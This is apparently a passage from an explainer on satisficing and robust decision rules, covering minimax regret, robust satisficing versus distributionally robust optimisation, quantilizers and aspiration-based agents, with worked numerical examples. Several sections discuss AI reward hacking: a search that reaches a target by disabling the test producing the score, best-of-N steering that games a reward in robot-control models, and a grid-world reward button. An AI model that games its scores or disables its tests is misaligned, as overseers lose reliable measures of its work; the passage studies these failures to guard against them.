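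One difficulty is that counting futures seems to require probabilities. Suppose plan P is acceptable in seven of ten futures and plan Q in six. If an analyst splits one future in which only Q is acceptable into three slightly different versions, P is acceptable in seven of twelve and Q in eight. Q now looks more robust, although nothing about the world has changed. To avoid this, the analyst has to decide how much weight each future deserves, and those weights behave like probabilities.

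Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial answer. The planner can count *probability distributions* instead of futures, specifically those that fit the evidence and give a plan an acceptable expected result. Some philosophers hold that no single distribution is correct when evidence is poor, so on their view a weight on a distribution is not the probability that it is correct. But this answer does not help a planner who counts futures, since exactly one of them will happen. It also conflicts with how some researchers describe the probabilities, because calling them unknown suggests that a correct set of probabilities exists.

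Mogensen and Thorstad also use voting theory to argue for counting the distributions under which a plan is acceptable rather than those under which it is best. Suppose a policy combining taxes and subsidies is best under 60% of the distributions, and a tax alone is best under 40%. If the planner considers two versions of the combined policy and each is best under 30%, the tax wins with 40%. Counting acceptable plans avoids this, because both versions can be acceptable under the same distribution. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as a strong reason to prefer satisficing to choosing the plan that is most often best, but note that some other voting method might be better than both.

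### Acceptable cost or low regret

The advantage over counting first places depends on a fixed definition of "acceptable". Lempert and colleagues usually define it as low regret, so that a plan will not look like a poor choice in hindsight. *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* lists minimax regret (choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret) and info-gap theory among the methods for identifying robust strategies.

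The two definitions can rank the same plans very differently. Suppose a coastal town can afford a total of £100 million for a sea wall and any later flood damage. The table shows invented total costs in millions of pounds.

| Plan | Small sea-level rise | Medium rise | Large rise | Futures within budget | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 20 | 60 | 130 | 2 | 32 |
| Medium wall | 50 | 65 | 110 | 2 | 30 |
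| High wall | 90 | 92 | 98 | 3 | 70 |

The high wall is the only plan that always stays within the budget, but it has by far the largest regret. If the sea rises only a little, the town will have spent £90 million where £20 million would have been enough, wasting £70 million. Minimax regret selects the medium wall, which exceeds the budget if the rise is large. The high wall is the better choice if going over budget would bankrupt the town, but its extra cost is hard to defend if the budget is only a rough guide.

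A plan's regret also depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose someone adds a plan to rely on sandbags, which would cost £10 million with a small rise, £140 million with a medium one and £250 million with a large one. Its maximum regret is £152 million, so minimax regret would not select it. But it is the cheapest plan if the rise is small, so adding it raises the medium wall's maximum regret to £40 million. The low wall's maximum regret stays at £32 million, so minimax regret now selects the low wall.

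Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a good reason to use a fixed threshold, which would stay the same if the sandbags were added. They also say it suits catastrophes better, since an outcome can be a disaster even if no available plan could have prevented it. But a count of successes ignores how far a plan misses the target, as does the probability of reaching a fixed target.

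## Limiting the shortfall when the probabilities are wrong

A decision maker can also accept that an option will sometimes miss its target, and limit the shortfall. Long, Sim and Zhou (2021) propose such a rule in *Robust Satisficing*. They credit the idea of robust satisficing to Schwartz and colleagues, but their rule differs from info-gap theory, which finds the largest error at which an option still meets the target.

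The planner starts with a target cost τ and a *reference distribution*, usually the past observations with equal weight on each. The rule picks the option x with the smallest k for which

E_P[cost of x] − τ ≤ k × Δ(P, P̂) for every possible distribution P.

Here P̂ is the reference distribution and Δ(P, P̂) is the distance between it and P. The left-hand side is the average amount by which the option's cost would exceed the target if P were the true distribution. When P equals P̂, the distance is zero, so the option's average cost on the data must not exceed the target. For any other P, the permitted excess grows in proportion to the distance. The smallest k that satisfies the constraint for an option is its *fragility*. If k is 2 and the true distribution is 3 units from P̂, the average cost exceeds the target by at most 6. For profits or returns, the left-hand side becomes the target minus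 the average return.

Long and colleagues mainly use the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the theatre had judged its riskier touring contract by 20 past tours, none of which made the £100,000 loss. Correcting the distribution means moving 5% of the probability from a £60,000 profit to that loss, so the distance is 5% of £160,000, or £8,000. Some other measures, including KL divergence, work only for distributions that give no probability to outcomes missing from the data, so with them the rule would offer no protection against the loss.

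### A portfolio of two assets

Suppose asset A returned 25%, 10% and −5% over three years, an average of 10%, and asset B returned 8%, 6% and 4%, an average of 6%. The investor measures distance in percentage points and adds the errors in the two assets. If A's first return should have been 1% rather than 25%, a third of the probability moves by 24 points, so the distance is 8 points and A's true average is 2%.

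Let x be the share of the money in A.

1. On the data, the portfolio's average return is 10x + 6(1 − x) = 6 + 4x.
2. It meets the target τ if x is at least (τ − 6)/4.
3. An error of a given size does most damage when it lowers the return of the asset with the larger share. If returns can take any value, the fragility is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x.
4. The rule selects the share closest to one half that still meets the target.

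| Target | Share in A | Fragility | Average return if A truly averages 2% | Average return if B truly averages −2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1.00 | 2% | 10% |
| 9% | 75% | 0.75 | 3% | 7% |
| 8% | 50% | 0.50 | 4% | 4% |

In the last two columns, the true distribution is 8 units from the data. If A is overestimated, each portfolio misses its target by 8 times its fragility, the most the rule permits. If B is overestimated, the investor who put everything in A loses nothing. Lowering the target to 7% does not change the portfolio, because an equal split already has the lowest possible fragility.

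The spread of past returns has no effect here because the investor cares only about the average. Long and colleagues also give versions that replace the average with conditional value-at-risk, for planners who care about bad outcomes.

The choice also depends on how the investor measures distance. An investor who trusts the figures for B more than those for A might count each point of error in B as four units. The fragility is then the larger of x and (1 − x)/4, and with a target of 7% the rule puts 25% in A instead of 50%. This weighting of errors therefore matters as much here as the error scales do in info-gap theory.

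### Five conditions on fragility

Long and colleagues show that fragility satisfies five conditions. In the list, an option's "excess" is its cost minus the target.

- If one option's excess is at least as large as another's in every circumstance, its fragility is at least as high.
- Doubling the excess doubles the fragility, and the same holds for any other multiple.
- The fragility of two excesses added together is no more than the sum of their separate fragilities.
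- An option that never exceeds the target has a fragility of zero.
- An option that exceeds the target on average under the reference distribution has infinite fragility.

Together, the second and third conditions favour diversification. With a target of 6%, either asset alone has a fragility of 1, while an equal mix has a fragility of 0.5.

Long and colleagues also prove the converse, that under some technical conditions any score that satisfies the list is the fragility for some way of measuring distance. With KL divergence, for example, fragility is related to a riskiness index that Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano proposed in 2008. A planner therefore cannot use the list to choose a distance.

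Because of the last condition, the rule rejects an option that falls even slightly short of the target on past data, however steady it is, and keeps one that reached the target by luck. The rule can therefore select an overestimated option, although it limits the damage from doing so. If A's true average is 6% and the 10% in the past data was a fluke, an investor with a target of 9% will still put three-quarters of the money in A.

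### Fixing a radius instead

The main alternative is *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO). The planner chooses a radius r, considers every distribution within that distance of the reference distribution, and picks the option with the best worst-case average. If the true distribution lies within the radius, the option's actual average will be at least as good as its worst-case average.

The radius r is hard to choose. A theorem bounds the probability that the true distribution lies within a given distance of the data, but the bound contains constants that are hard to estimate, and Long and colleagues expect it to be loose. Analysts usually test several radii on held-out data, which is hard with a small sample. Long and colleagues argue that planners will find a target easier to state than a radius because it is in the same units as their objective.

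In the two-asset example, the worst-case average return is 6 + 4x minus the radius r times the larger share. If r is below 4, DRO puts everything in A. If r is above 4, it splits the money equally. At exactly 4, every portfolio with at least half the money in A is equally good. No radius singles out the portfolio with 75% in A, which a target of 9% selects.

Long and colleagues find a similar contrast in an ordering problem that compares single forecasts rather than distributions. In a version with invented numbers, a relief agency has ten depots, and each may need up to 100 generators. A generator costs 1 unit if ordered in advance and 2 units in an emergency. The reference forecast is that no depot will need any, and the distance from it is the total number needed.

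If the agency protects itself against a total need of up to 400, it orders nothing, because the whole need could arise at four depots, leaving any stock at the other six unused. With a cost target of 200, the agency orders 20 generators for each depot, which gives a fragility of 1.6.

| Generators needed | Cost of ordering none | Cost of ordering 20 per depot | Highest cost the rule permits |
|---|---|---|---|
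| None | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 at one depot | 200 | 360 | 360 |
| 50 at every depot | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 100 at every depot | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

The advance order costs more when the forecast is nearly right and less when the need is widespread. Which plan is better on average depends on how likely each case is, which neither method estimates.

A fixed radius can also leave the planner indifferent between a sensible plan and a careless one. Another of Long and colleagues' examples amounts to packing a bag that holds 10 kg. There are ten useful items and, say, two useless ones, each weighing up to 1 kg. If the planner assumes that all twelve together weigh no more than 10 kg, packing the useless items does no harm. Robust satisficing leaves them out because, if the assumption is wrong, the bag could weigh as much as 12 kg.

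However, the two methods often lead to the same decision. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that for a given radius there is a target with which robust satisficing has the same solution as DRO. Where this holds, the planner chooses whether to state a radius or a target, and the protection is the same.

### Better than trusting the data?

Both methods should at least improve on taking the data at face value. Long and colleagues tested robust satisficing on an investment portfolio and on a network of locations that order stock. They report that it performed better on fresh data by several measures, and so reduced the optimizer's curse.

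Sim and colleagues extend the method to planners who first predict the uncertain quantities with a linear regression. The regression coefficients may be wrong too. They cite a rule of thumb that predicting ten quantities from two pieces of information takes at least 1,090 observations, or more than 20 years of weekly data.

1. Set a target relative to the reward that the regression predicts for the best decision. Find the lowest fragility with which any decision can reach it, treating the coefficients as correct.
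2. Set a second, less ambitious target.
3. Among decisions whose fragility for the second target is below the level found in step 1, choose the one that errors in the coefficients affect least.

On real data about wine investments and the pricing of several products, the procedure earned higher average rewards at lower risk than optimising the predictions directly. The improvement was greatest when data were scarce. The procedure allows for errors in the coefficients as well as in the probabilities, but it still assumes that the relationship is linear.

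Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, provide guarantees for decisions based on N independent observations. They assume that extreme values are rare and that the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the uncertain quantities. The target τ is the lowest average loss achievable on the data, plus a tolerance of ε times that loss. Then, with a probability the analyst chooses,

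true average loss ≤ τ + k(r_N + d).

Here r_N bounds the distance between the sample and the distribution it came from, and d is the distance from that distribution to the one in which the decision will apply. If conditions have not changed since the analyst collected the data, d is zero. A looser target raises τ but lowers k, so the bound shows the trade-off between performance on the data and protection against error.

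The sampling term r_N can shrink very slowly. Halving it takes about four times as much data with one or two uncertain quantities and about a thousand times as much with ten.

Li and colleagues also bound how much worse the decision is than the best possible one. If J is the lowest achievable loss in the new conditions, the difference is at most

εJ + (2 + ε)L(r_N + d).

This bound increases with ε, so it is smallest when the tolerance is zero and the decision maker minimises the average loss on the data. It shows that a small tolerance does little harm, but it does not show that robust satisficing does better than ordinary minimisation.

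The case for an improvement therefore rests on their simulations, in which they estimated the coefficients of a linear model. With ten coefficients and no change in conditions, robust satisficing did better than ordinary minimisation in small samples, and its lead shrank as the samples grew. In a second test, they changed the two true coefficients after fitting the model. The methods performed about equally well when the coefficients changed by less than 5%, and robust satisficing was almost always ahead when they changed by more than 12.5%.

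But every change in that test moved the coefficients towards zero, for example from 2 and −1 to 1.8 and −0.9. Robust methods tend to produce coefficients closer to zero, and Li and colleagues say they chose the changes with this in mind. If the true coefficients had moved away from zero, the same tendency could have made the predictions worse.

### Better than fixing a radius?

DRO tends to do better when the planner knows how far the true distribution is from the reference distribution, and robust satisficing when the planner misjudges that distance. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the two methods' best results were about the same, as expected, because every tolerance has a matching radius that gives the same coefficients. But robust satisficing was less sensitive to the choice of setting. DRO's mean squared error rose as high as 0.30 when the radius was within 15% of its best value,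 while the error for robust satisficing stayed at about 0.125 when the target, measured as a multiple of the lowest loss on the data, was within 15% of its best value. This is an advantage only if analysts can judge a good target about as accurately as a good radius.

Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, study a learner who makes a sequence of decisions. In each round, the learner picks an action before seeing the conditions that will affect its reward, and has only a distribution for those conditions that may be wrong. Their algorithm, RoBOS, keeps an optimistic estimate of each action's reward under each condition and picks the action with the lowest estimated fragility.

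No algorithm can guarantee a small total shortfall if the distribution is badly wrong in every round, so their bound on the shortfall includes the sum of the errors in the distribution. They also prove a bound without that term, but for it they measure the shortfall from a lower benchmark that already accounts for the error. This benchmark is the target minus the product of the lowest achievable fragility and the error.

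In the first simulation, only one action met the target. A DRO algorithm found it when the radius was set to the exact distance between the assumed and true distributions. With a radius a third as large or three times as large, it settled on actions that missed the target. RoBOS found the right action without a radius. Across a wide range of targets, its average reward stayed competitive with DRO's, although low targets led it to a safer, less rewarding action.

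They also simulated insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, who often misjudge the carbohydrates in a meal. The target was a blood glucose reading within 10 mg/dl of 112.5. DRO could do better than RoBOS when it was given the exact error in the assumed distribution for each round, but did worse when that error was under- or overestimated.

Comparisons between the two methods also depend on how researchers pair targets with radii. Ma, Lu and Long (2026), in *From Optimization to Satisficing*, consider a seller who does not know how much a buyer is willing to pay, a problem economists call *screening*. The seller's reference distribution has valuations spread evenly between $0 and $1. Both methods tell the seller to draw a price at random from a range, with higher prices less likely. They give identical prices when

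τ = G + r / ln(h/l),

where G is the average revenue that DRO guarantees for radius r, and l and h are the lowest and highest prices in the range.

For most of their comparisons, Ma and colleagues instead set the target equal to G. When the target is $0.20, this means comparing robust satisficing with DRO at a radius of about 0.03. But by their formula, robust satisficing with that target gives the same prices as DRO with a radius of about 0.14. The comparison is therefore between a more cautious and a less cautious setting of the same method.

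They prove that when targets and radii are paired in this way, robust satisficing leaves every buyer at least as well off as DRO does, under a condition that many common distributions meet. In simulations, robust satisficing earned the seller more than DRO when the target was high and most buyers had low valuations. DRO earned more when the target was lower or valuations were less concentrated at the low end.

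In one of their examples, the target is $0.20 and half the buyers value the product at $0.25.

| Valuation | Share of buyers | Chance of buying (robust satisficing) | Chance of buying (DRO) | Average payment (robust satisficing) | Average payment (DRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 50% | 31% | 0% | $0.06 | $0.00 |
| $0.50 | 30% | 70% | 62% | $0.20 | $0.23 |
| $0.75 | 20% | 93% | 100% | $0.34 | $0.46 |

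Robust satisficing gives the poorest buyers some chance to buy, but either method earns the seller only about $0.16 on average. A fixed price of $0.40 would earn $0.20 and meet the target, but its fragility is more than three times that of the random prices. Low fragility limits how bad the result can be across all distributions, but another option may still do better under the true distribution.

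### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee weakens as the true distribution moves further from the reference distribution. With a cost target of 200, the relief agency's rule permits a cost of 1,800 if every depot needs 100 generators. The agency does not know how far apart the two distributions are, so it cannot convert a fragility of 1.6 into a likely overspend. Statistical results such as Li and colleagues' help with the part of the distance that comes from sampling, but nobody can calculate from old data how much conditions will change.

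A more serious limit is that the rule applies the same cost or reward function to every distribution. In the insulin simulation, the reward depends on a single blood glucose reading, 150 minutes after the meal. Suppose one dose gives a reading of 112 but glucose falls to a dangerous 50 an hour later, while a smaller dose gives a reading of 119 and keeps glucose above 100 afterwards. Both doses meet the target. If the first dose also keeps the reading within the target range under larger errors in the carbohydrate estimate, it has the lower fragility and the rule selects it.

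Even if the patient judged every meal perfectly, making the assumed distribution correct, the rule would still select the dangerous dose. Considering more distributions of meal size would not help, because the later fall does not affect the reward under any of them. The rule can avoid that dose only if the reward includes a later reading.

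## Choosing among the options that meet the target

A target separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones, but something else has to determine which acceptable option the decision maker takes. In the insulin example, choosing by fragility led to the dangerous dose. In goal programming, several plans can tie at zero deviation, and the farmer's profit depended on which plan was planted.

### Four ways to choose

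The earlier example, in which a recording fault gave 1% of options meaningless scores between 0 and 10, shows how much this choice can matter. With a target of 2, about 31 of every 1,000 options pass, and 8 of those have faulty scores. The table compares four ways of choosing from a list of 1,000.

| Choice | Chance that the chosen option's score is faulty | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 99.9% | Almost 0 |
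| Random acceptable option | 26% | 1.75 |
| First acceptable option found by a search that favours faulty scores | 78% | 0.52 |
| Random option that also passes an independent check | 1% | 2.37 |

The third row assumes that the search is ten times as likely to find a faulty option as a correctly scored one. This can happen when it is easier to raise a score by disturbing the measurement than by raising the true value. The search stops at the same target as the random choice, but its result is much worse.

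In the last row, a second measurement has its own 1% fault rate, and the decision maker picks at random from the options that reach 2 on both. Both measurements are faulty for only 0.3% of these options. If both measurements came from the same faulty record, adding the second would not rule out any options, and the chance of a faulty score would still be 26%.

With an independent check in place, a decision maker can gain by taking the highest first score among the options that pass both tests. This gives an average true value of about 3.0 from a list of 1,000, but the average falls back to 1.75 from a list of a million, because the highest first score is then almost certainly faulty again. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses a similar arrangement for language models, maximising one score while requiring the others to reach thresholds. It leaves open whether this reduces the harm from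 optimising a faulty score too hard.

*Soft best-of-N* draws one of N candidates at random, giving higher-scoring ones a higher probability. A setting β controls how strongly the draw favors them. At β = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches taking the highest score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the rule on models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, the better settings raised the share of tasks completed safely by 8–9 percentage points from 43.8%, while the lowest β lost most of that gain. No single β was best for both safe completion and avoiding safety violations under every type of error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

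### Drawing from a trusted source

A random choice from the acceptable set is only as safe as the options in it. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the *quantilizer*, a rule that limits the danger by starting from a base distribution, a trusted way of generating options, such as the actions people ordinarily take. The quantilizer ranks these options by proxy score and draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Options within that fraction keep their relative frequencies, so an action people take twice as often as another is twice as likely to be drawn.

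Let γ(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution, P(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its harm, which is never negative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Taylor showed the quantilizer's expected harm, Σ P(a)c(a), is at most 1/q times the expected harm from drawing directly from the base distribution, Σ γ(a)c(a).

1. The quantilizer drops every option outside the top fraction and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to one. No option's probability P(a) is therefore higher than γ(a)/q.
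2. The expected harm is the sum of P(a)c(a) over all the options.
3. It follows that

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

Suppose one ordinary action in a million causes a disaster. With q = 10%, the chance of a disaster is at most one in 100,000, even if the disastrous actions score highest. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are dangerous or how to measure the harm.

No rule with the quantilizer's guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score. A rule that gave any option a probability above γ(a)/q would break the guarantee if only that option were harmful. Within this limit, the quantilizer maximizes the expected score by giving the best-scoring options their full γ(a)/q until the probabilities add up to one.

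A comment on the post *explained simply quantilizers* recommends drawing N options from the base distribution and taking the best, as a simpler rule that is almost as good as quantilizing. Its expected harm is at most N times that of the base distribution, because each draw adds one more chance of including a harmful option. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% averages 1.75. Both rules multiply expected harm by at most ten, so the quantilizer gets a higher average score under the same bound.

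The difference grows with the size of the pool. Someone who draws 1,000 options and picks at random from the best 100 still multiplies the harm by at most ten, but taking the single best could multiply it by 1,000.

### Stopping at the first acceptable draw

Simon's rule of taking the first acceptable option can have the same guarantee. Suppose a decision maker draws options independently from the base distribution and stops at the first that reaches the target. Let q be the share of options that pass. The search gets as far as the kth draw with probability (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹, and an acceptable option a comes up on that draw with probability γ(a). Adding over all possible draws, the probability of ending with option a is

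γ(a)[1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = γ(a)/q.

This is the quantilizer's formula, so the same bound applies. The decision maker examines 1/q options on average, which is also the value of the bound.

The house seller with a target of £330,000 examined five offers on average, because one in five was high enough. If 1% of all buyers are fraudulent, the accepted buyer is fraudulent at most 5% of the time, even if every fraudulent buyer offers more than £330,000. In the list with faulty scores, 1% of scores are faulty and the search examines about 33 options on average, so the chance of picking an option with a faulty score is at most 33%. The random choice had a 26% chance of picking one, which is lower because a fifth of the faulty scores fall short of the target.

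The same reasoning applies to any rule that draws options independently from a trusted base distribution and picks one of them. The chosen option cannot do more harm than all the drawn options combined, and the expected harm of each draw is the base distribution's average harm. For example, Khalaf and colleagues propose taking the best of a random number of draws, which has one setting to tune, while soft best-of-N has two. The expected harm of their rule is at most the average number of draws times the base distribution's average harm.

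When good options become scarce, a decision maker with a fixed target searches longer and the possible harm rises, while one with a fixed q accepts lower scores and keeps the same bound on possible harm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) defines its quantilising agent by a threshold on the reward, and leaves open how an agent could adjust that threshold as it learns.

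The guarantee does not cover a search that steers towards high scores. Suppose one plan in ten reaches the target by ordinary means, and one in a million reaches it by disabling the test that produces the score. Someone who draws plans at random until one reaches the target will choose a plan that disables the test at most once in 100,000 searches. A search that repeatedly makes whatever change raises the score fastest could choose such a plan every time, even with the same target. It may also need only a few steps, so the number of plans it examined does not limit the harm.

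Choosing at random also partly addresses Armstrong's concern that a satisficing machine might turn itself into a maximiser. MIRI points out that maximising can be an effective way to satisfice but is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. If building a maximiser is extremely rare under the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to do it. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that a quantilizer that improves itself or builds other agents has no special reason to make the result a quantilizer too.

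### Where the bound gives little protection

The bound is a multiple of the harm expected under the base distribution, so it is useful only if harmful options are rare there. Suppose one past road scheme in five cut a village in two, and the agency's model omits that harm. If the agency draws from the top 20% of past schemes, the bound does not rule out that every scheme in that group divided a village. A quantilizer therefore guards against rare, severe errors in the proxy much better than against common ones.

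MIRI notes a related problem with base distributions in which ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad results. Suppose ordinary actions cause an average of 5 units of harm and 5 units of benefit that the proxy does not measure. With q = 10%, the harm could rise to 50 units, and nothing guarantees that the benefit would rise as well.

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of past practice are one possible source, but a machine that learns from them may wrongly estimate how often people take an action. If it generates a dangerous action 1,000 times as often as people do, a bound based on human behaviour will be 1,000 times too low.

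#### Repeated choices

Repeated choices can also make the bound useless. For example, a program might decide every minute whether to buy or sell one share, when ordinary traders do each half the time. With q = 50%, the program always takes whichever action scores higher. Over 20 minutes, it produces a sequence that ordinary trading would produce about once in a million times. If each trade causes harm separately, the total harm is at most twice the ordinary amount. But if one particular sequence triggers a crash, 20 cautious choices can make that crash certain.

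The designer can avoid this by applying the quantilizer to whole sequences, but performance will be somewhat lower. Suppose there are two choices, each with a score equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 under the base distribution.

| Method | Average total score | Largest multiple of the harm from any pair |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both from the base distribution | 1.00 | 1 |
| Draw from the top 12.5% of pairs | 1.67 | 8 |
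| Draw from the top 12.5% for each choice | 1.88 | 64 |

Ranking every possible sequence of actions soon becomes impractical. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to multi-step policies and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm treats the unknown harm as a penalty within each step's reward, so it does not cover harm that comes only from a combination of steps.

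#### Choosing q

A smaller q gives higher proxy scores and a weaker guarantee. The next table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that one in a million ordinary actions would cause a disaster.

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
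| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 4.95 | Certain |

Each tenfold cut in q raises the score by less than the last but multiplies the worst possible risk by ten. *Embedded Agency* calls quantilizing risky because performance can appear to improve as someone keeps lowering q, until the quantilizer fails, perhaps suddenly. The bound can't be used to predict when that will happen, because the timing depends on how many of the harmful options have high scores.

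With best-of-N, raising N has a similar effect to lowering q, and performance can start to decline early. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong and performance got worse once N exceeded 16.

### Aiming at the target rather than above it

A decision maker can also reject options that score well above the target. In the list with faulty scores, picking at random from options scoring between 2 and 3 lowers the chance of picking one with a faulty score from 26% to 4.5% and raises the average true value from 1.75 to 2.21. The upper limit works because correct scores above 3 are rare and most faulty ones are above 3. The limit would make things worse if the fault always produced a score of 2.5.

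SatisfIA, a research project on non-maximising agents hosted at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, takes this approach. It rejects ordinary satisficing because a satisficer still has an objective where more is better. Its agents instead have *aspirations*, desired ranges for measurable quantities, such as keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. This leaves the agent some freedom in how to meet the aspiration, which the researchers hope to use for safety.

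Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Jobst Heitzig and Joss Oliver describe an algorithm for such agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. In the simplest case, the agent takes a series of actions that add to a running total, and its task is to make the *expected* total equal a target E. Let V_min be the lowest expected total that any policy can achieve from the starting point and V_max the highest. The task is feasible exactly when

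V_min ≤ E ≤ V_max.

Suppose an agent has to buy an average of 40 litres of paint. It can order from a shop or do nothing. There is an 80% chance that the shop has paint, and if so, the agent can buy 30 or 60 litres. V_min is zero and V_max is 0.8 × 60 = 48, so the target is feasible.

1. The agent works out the range of expected totals for each action. Ordering gives between 0.8 × 30 = 24 and 48 litres.
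2. The target of 40 lies in that range, so the agent can order. Its target is two-thirds of the way from 24 to 48.
3. If the shop has paint, the possible totals are now 30 to 60. The agent sets its new target two-thirds of the way along this range, at 50.
4. It meets that target by buying 60 litres with probability 2/3 and 30 litres with probability 1/3.

The average is 0.8 × 50 = 40 litres, as required. If no single action's range includes the target, the agent takes one action that would overshoot and one that would fall short, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities set so that the average outcome meets the target.

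The general guarantee works in the same way. After each step, the average of the new targets across all possible outcomes, plus any gain already made, equals the old target. The expected total therefore stays at E if the agent's model gives the correct probabilities. If the shop has paint only half the time, the agent buys 25 litres on average.

Even with a perfect model, meeting the average does not make the agent's behaviour moderate. It could also follow the maximising policy with probability

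p = (E − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)

and the minimising policy otherwise. In the paint example, it would buy as much as possible with probability 5/6 and do nothing with probability 1/6, which again averages 40 litres. For an agent managing the climate, an equal chance of 9 degrees of cooling and 11 degrees of warming averages one degree of warming, within the desired range. So the choice of actions matters as much here as it does for a satisficer.

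Dima and colleagues' algorithm leaves room for further criteria when choosing those actions. They suggest several.

- Low *variance* keeps the actual total close to its expected value. A shop that always had exactly 40 litres would be the best choice by this criterion.
- Low *disordering potential* keeps the agent out of positions from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a fault or deliberately.
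- Closeness to a *default policy*, perhaps learned from people doing similar tasks, has much the same purpose as a base distribution.
- *Random choice* among adequate actions makes it unlikely that the agent picks one that is special in a harmful way.

One proposal is to combine the safety criteria into a score that makes safer actions more likely without always selecting the safest. It advises against maximising or minimising any of the criteria, because that would bring back the problem the design is meant to avoid.

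The full algorithm handles several quantities at once. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying a total of ten apples and oranges for at most €1 each. An aspiration is then a set of acceptable combinations of averages. The agent first finds a few reference policies whose expected results surround one acceptable combination. At each step, it uses the further criteria to choose one action freely, then randomizes between it and other actions to keep the averages acceptable, giving the freely chosen action as much probability as this allows.

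An agent can also start with an ordinary satisficing goal, an expected total of at least E. As the algorithm passes the goal from step to step, it may narrow the acceptable range enough to exclude the highest possible total. Dima and colleagues say the agent then avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

However, the guarantee covers only the quantities in the aspiration. If buying the paint requires a dangerous shortcut that the model omits, an agent that wants exactly 40 litres can take it as readily as one that wants at least 40. Any protection must come from the further criteria, which depend on a good default policy or accurate predictions of what the agent's actions could lead to.

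### Learning to hit a target

Dima and colleagues assume that the agent already has a model of its environment small enough to calculate with. They report that preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest an agent could learn the necessary values by trial and error instead. Earlier tests from a two-month internship that Heitzig supervised were less encouraging. Those tests applied an adapted version of *Q-learning*, a method in which an agent learns the expected future reward of each action, to a repeated choice among slot machines, a boat race on a grid and a walk through an empty room.

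The simplest version aimed for a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest-valued action to the highest-valued one at every step. Average reward rose in proportion to λ on the slot machines, but seemed to rise with λ² in the boat race. In one example the average reward was 20λ², so an agent with λ = 0.5 would earn 5 rather than the 10 it would earn if reward were proportional to λ. A designer therefore could not reliably set λ to produce a particular total.

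The next version gave the agent a target for the total and updated it after every step. Subtracting each reward from the target can leave the agent with an impossible task. For example, an agent with a target of 10 that receives 15 on its first step would have to lose 5 afterwards. Rescaling the target, as in the paint example, avoids this in theory but was less stable than subtraction in the tests. At first, the agents underestimated their future rewards, so they took the highest-valued actions early and overshot the target. Later in training, they learned to bring the average down by avoiding rewards towards the end of each attempt.

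Training separate estimates of the upper and lower limits helped. After a million training steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction on the slot machines and in the boat race, but the method still performed poorly in the empty room.

These failures point to a kind of model error that affects an aspiration-based agent more than a maximiser. If every estimate is 25% too high, a maximiser still makes the same choice, because it only needs to know which action is best. An agent aiming for an exact total needs the estimates themselves to be right, so the same error would leave it with only 80% of its target.

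Capping the reward is another way to stop an agent from pursuing ever higher scores. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a cap on agents that had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents earned one reward for the task and another for relieving artificial "needs". They could also press a button that reset the needs and gave them the second reward without any progress on the task. The second reward could not exceed a total of 0.75 per attempt.

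Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that an agent could always earn more than 0.75 in total by solving the task, so solving it was the best policy. But agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Their behaviour stayed close to random, which suggests that the button interfered with learning, not that the agents had found a profitable exploit. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, the agents succeeded in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they succeeded in only 3 of 20.

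## Setting the target

In the examples so far, somebody had already chosen the target. A decision maker can base it on an outside need, past performance, or a share of the best result the model predicts. A badly chosen target can make the rule equivalent to maximisation.

### A need, a record or a share of the optimum

The farmer's model predicts £300 an acre for crop x and £200 for crop y, but suppose again that x really earns £180. The best plan is then to plant all 100 acres with y, which earns £20,000. The farmer needs £18,000 for rent and living costs, and earned £19,000 last year by planting half the land with each crop. For each target, the table shows the real earnings of the plans that meet it in the model.

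| Source of the target | Target | Lowest true profit of an acceptable plan | Highest true profit of an acceptable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | £18,000 | £10,800 | £20,000 |
| Last year's profit | £19,000 | £11,400 | £20,000 |
| 80% of the model's optimum | £24,000 | £14,400 | £19,200 |
| The model's optimum | £30,000 | £18,000 | £18,000 |

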